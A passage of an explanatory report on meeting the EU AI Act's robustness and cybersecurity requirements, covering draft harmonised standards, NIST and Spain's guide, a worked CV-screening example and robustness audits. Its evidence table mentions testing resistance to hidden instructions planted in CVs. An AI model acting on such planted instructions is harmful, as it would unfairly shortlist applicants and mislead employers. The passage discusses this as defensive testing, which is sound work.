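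Robustness and cybersecurity differ more clearly in their routes to compliance. A system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but there is no equivalent rule for robustness. Separate groups are also writing the technical standards for the two subjects, and a case near the boundary could be covered by both or neither. For example, prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a scanned CV with an accidental smudge could meet it.

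### Harmonised standards and their status

A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns legal requirements into technical specifications. Using one is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it gets a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system breaks the law.

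The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses. PrEN 18282 supports paragraph 5 of Article 15, so a provider that follows it would still have to show robustness to accidents another way.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. In October 2025 the two standards bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC, set a new target of late 2026 and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a draft can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

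The robustness standard is behind the one on cybersecurity, and catalogues differ on which part covers it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards institute, lists prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness" but summarises it as a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a European project that supports standards experts, lists the same part as "Transparency". ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Serbia's catalogue, keeps the older title and scope. Work began on 4 August 2026 on two further parts, which DIN lists as Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. The most likely explanation is that the committee has moved both subjects out of Part 2.

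| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In consultation from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Probably now transparency | Draft dated January 2027 in the German catalogue |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft is scheduled to take about eight months from the start of consultation to publication. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to enter consultation by late March 2027 to be published before 2 December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it. Providers of Annex III systems should therefore plan to show that their systems are robust without relying on a harmonised standard.

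prEN 18282 suggests what such a standard may look like, with sections on choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows, setting acceptance criteria and deciding which events trigger a new test. These topics are close to the parts of a robustness claim. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation.

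No general standard could sensibly set one error rate for both lifts and recruitment tools. But if a standard prescribes only a process, a provider could follow that process carefully, choose a lenient threshold and still gain the presumption of conformity. Further standards for particular products or uses could set the thresholds.

### The NIST framework and Spain's guide

NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. It groups robustness with validity and reliability and deals with attacks under security and resilience, which is much the same distinction as in the AI Act. It can help a company decide who is responsible for a risk and how to track it. But there is no fine for ignoring it, and following it brings no presumption of conformity in Europe.

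The Spanish guide (AESIA, 2025) covers testing in more detail and sets out six steps: choose robustness objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the system is robust enough. It also gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, a role in keeping performance consistent. It recommends that providers supply dashboards of robustness metrics and that deployers have enough training to notice and report a decline.

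One of the guide's examples is a system that helps to choose employees for promotion. Its provider sets thresholds for properties such as stability and sensitivity, and tests the system against them on data kept out of training. Because no suitable formal method exists, the provider combines statistical and empirical tests, and stores the results with each version of the model. The example is useful for planning, but it doesn't give the values of the thresholds or list the perturbations. Like ISO's draft, the guide lets developers set thresholds during development.

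AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025, before the law changed. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but a provider that follows this reference may now find a standard on transparency.

### From the legal text to evidence for a recruitment tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and proposes a shortlist. The tool uses another developer's general-purpose language model.

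Annex III lists recruitment, so the tool is probably high-risk, even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The Legal 500 reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants from their CVs is very likely profiling.

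The company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the tool is new or significantly redesigned after 2 December 2027, the company has to meet Article 15. The table shows how it might do so. The numbers are invented, and a real provider would have to justify them.

| Legal requirement | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | At least 90% of the applicants whom expert recruiters judge qualified reach the shortlist, for each type of job and each language | Fresh CVs that several recruiters have judged independently, with separate results for each group |
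| Consistent performance | That share stays above 90% and within three percentage points of its level at release | A monthly check of randomly chosen CVs, including rejected ones |
| Resilience to errors | Changing only the file type, layout or spelling alters the shortlist decision for fewer than 1% of CVs | For each kind of change, at most two altered decisions in 630 independent CVs |
| Fail-safe plan | The tool sends unreadable files to a person and never rejects them itself | 300 damaged files, with no automatic rejections |
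| Resilience to attack | Hidden instructions get fewer than 1% of unsuitable CVs onto the shortlist | 300 unsuitable CVs, with 15 attempts at each by testers who know the safeguards, and no successes |

If the company counts past hires as the right answers in the accuracy test, a tool can score well by copying the employer's old preferences, including unfair ones. Independent judgements by several recruiters are more expensive but better evidence.

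The monthly check of rejected CVs also helps prevent feedback loops. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how those the tool rejected would have performed. If the company retrained the tool only on hires, the tool could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

Testing cannot settle whether a 1% limit is "appropriate", because that is a judgement. An employer with 10,000 applicants a year could have up to 100 whose result depended on the format of their CV. A provider might defend the limit by showing that recruiters who read CVs themselves are less consistent, or by sending borderline cases to a person, but merely reporting that the tool passed would not justify it.

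### Who checks the evidence

The provider of a recruitment tool can assess its own product and sell it without approval from an outside body, though an authority may examine the evidence later. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, involve independent assessors. An independent audit would therefore be valuable even where the law does not require one.

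An audit goes further than a test of how a system behaves in certain conditions, because an auditor judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim that the system is robust. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what an audit of robustness should include. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and about 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers.

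The added requirement matters for a recruitment tool that depends on another company's model, but nobody has rated it yet. The high level of agreement is also limited evidence, because practitioners can easily agree that an audit should cover a topic when they don't have to pay for the work or choose between topics. The researchers have not tried the requirements in a real audit, so nobody knows whether they would help an auditor find more failures or how much they would cost to apply. For now, the requirements make a good checklist for planning an audit.

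Auditors and providers also need working software to run the tests. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free tools for testing robustness. Only five were active in January 2026, meaning that their code had changed in the previous 180 days. The paper estimated that a tool has about a 30% chance of remaining active for five years. Most of the tools focus on deep learning models and attacks on their inputs, and fewer support language models.

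A tool that is no longer maintained may still run correctly, but it may lack recent attacks or stop working with newer software. The recruitment company should therefore save the exact version of each tool with its results and, before each retest, check that the tool's attacks are still current.
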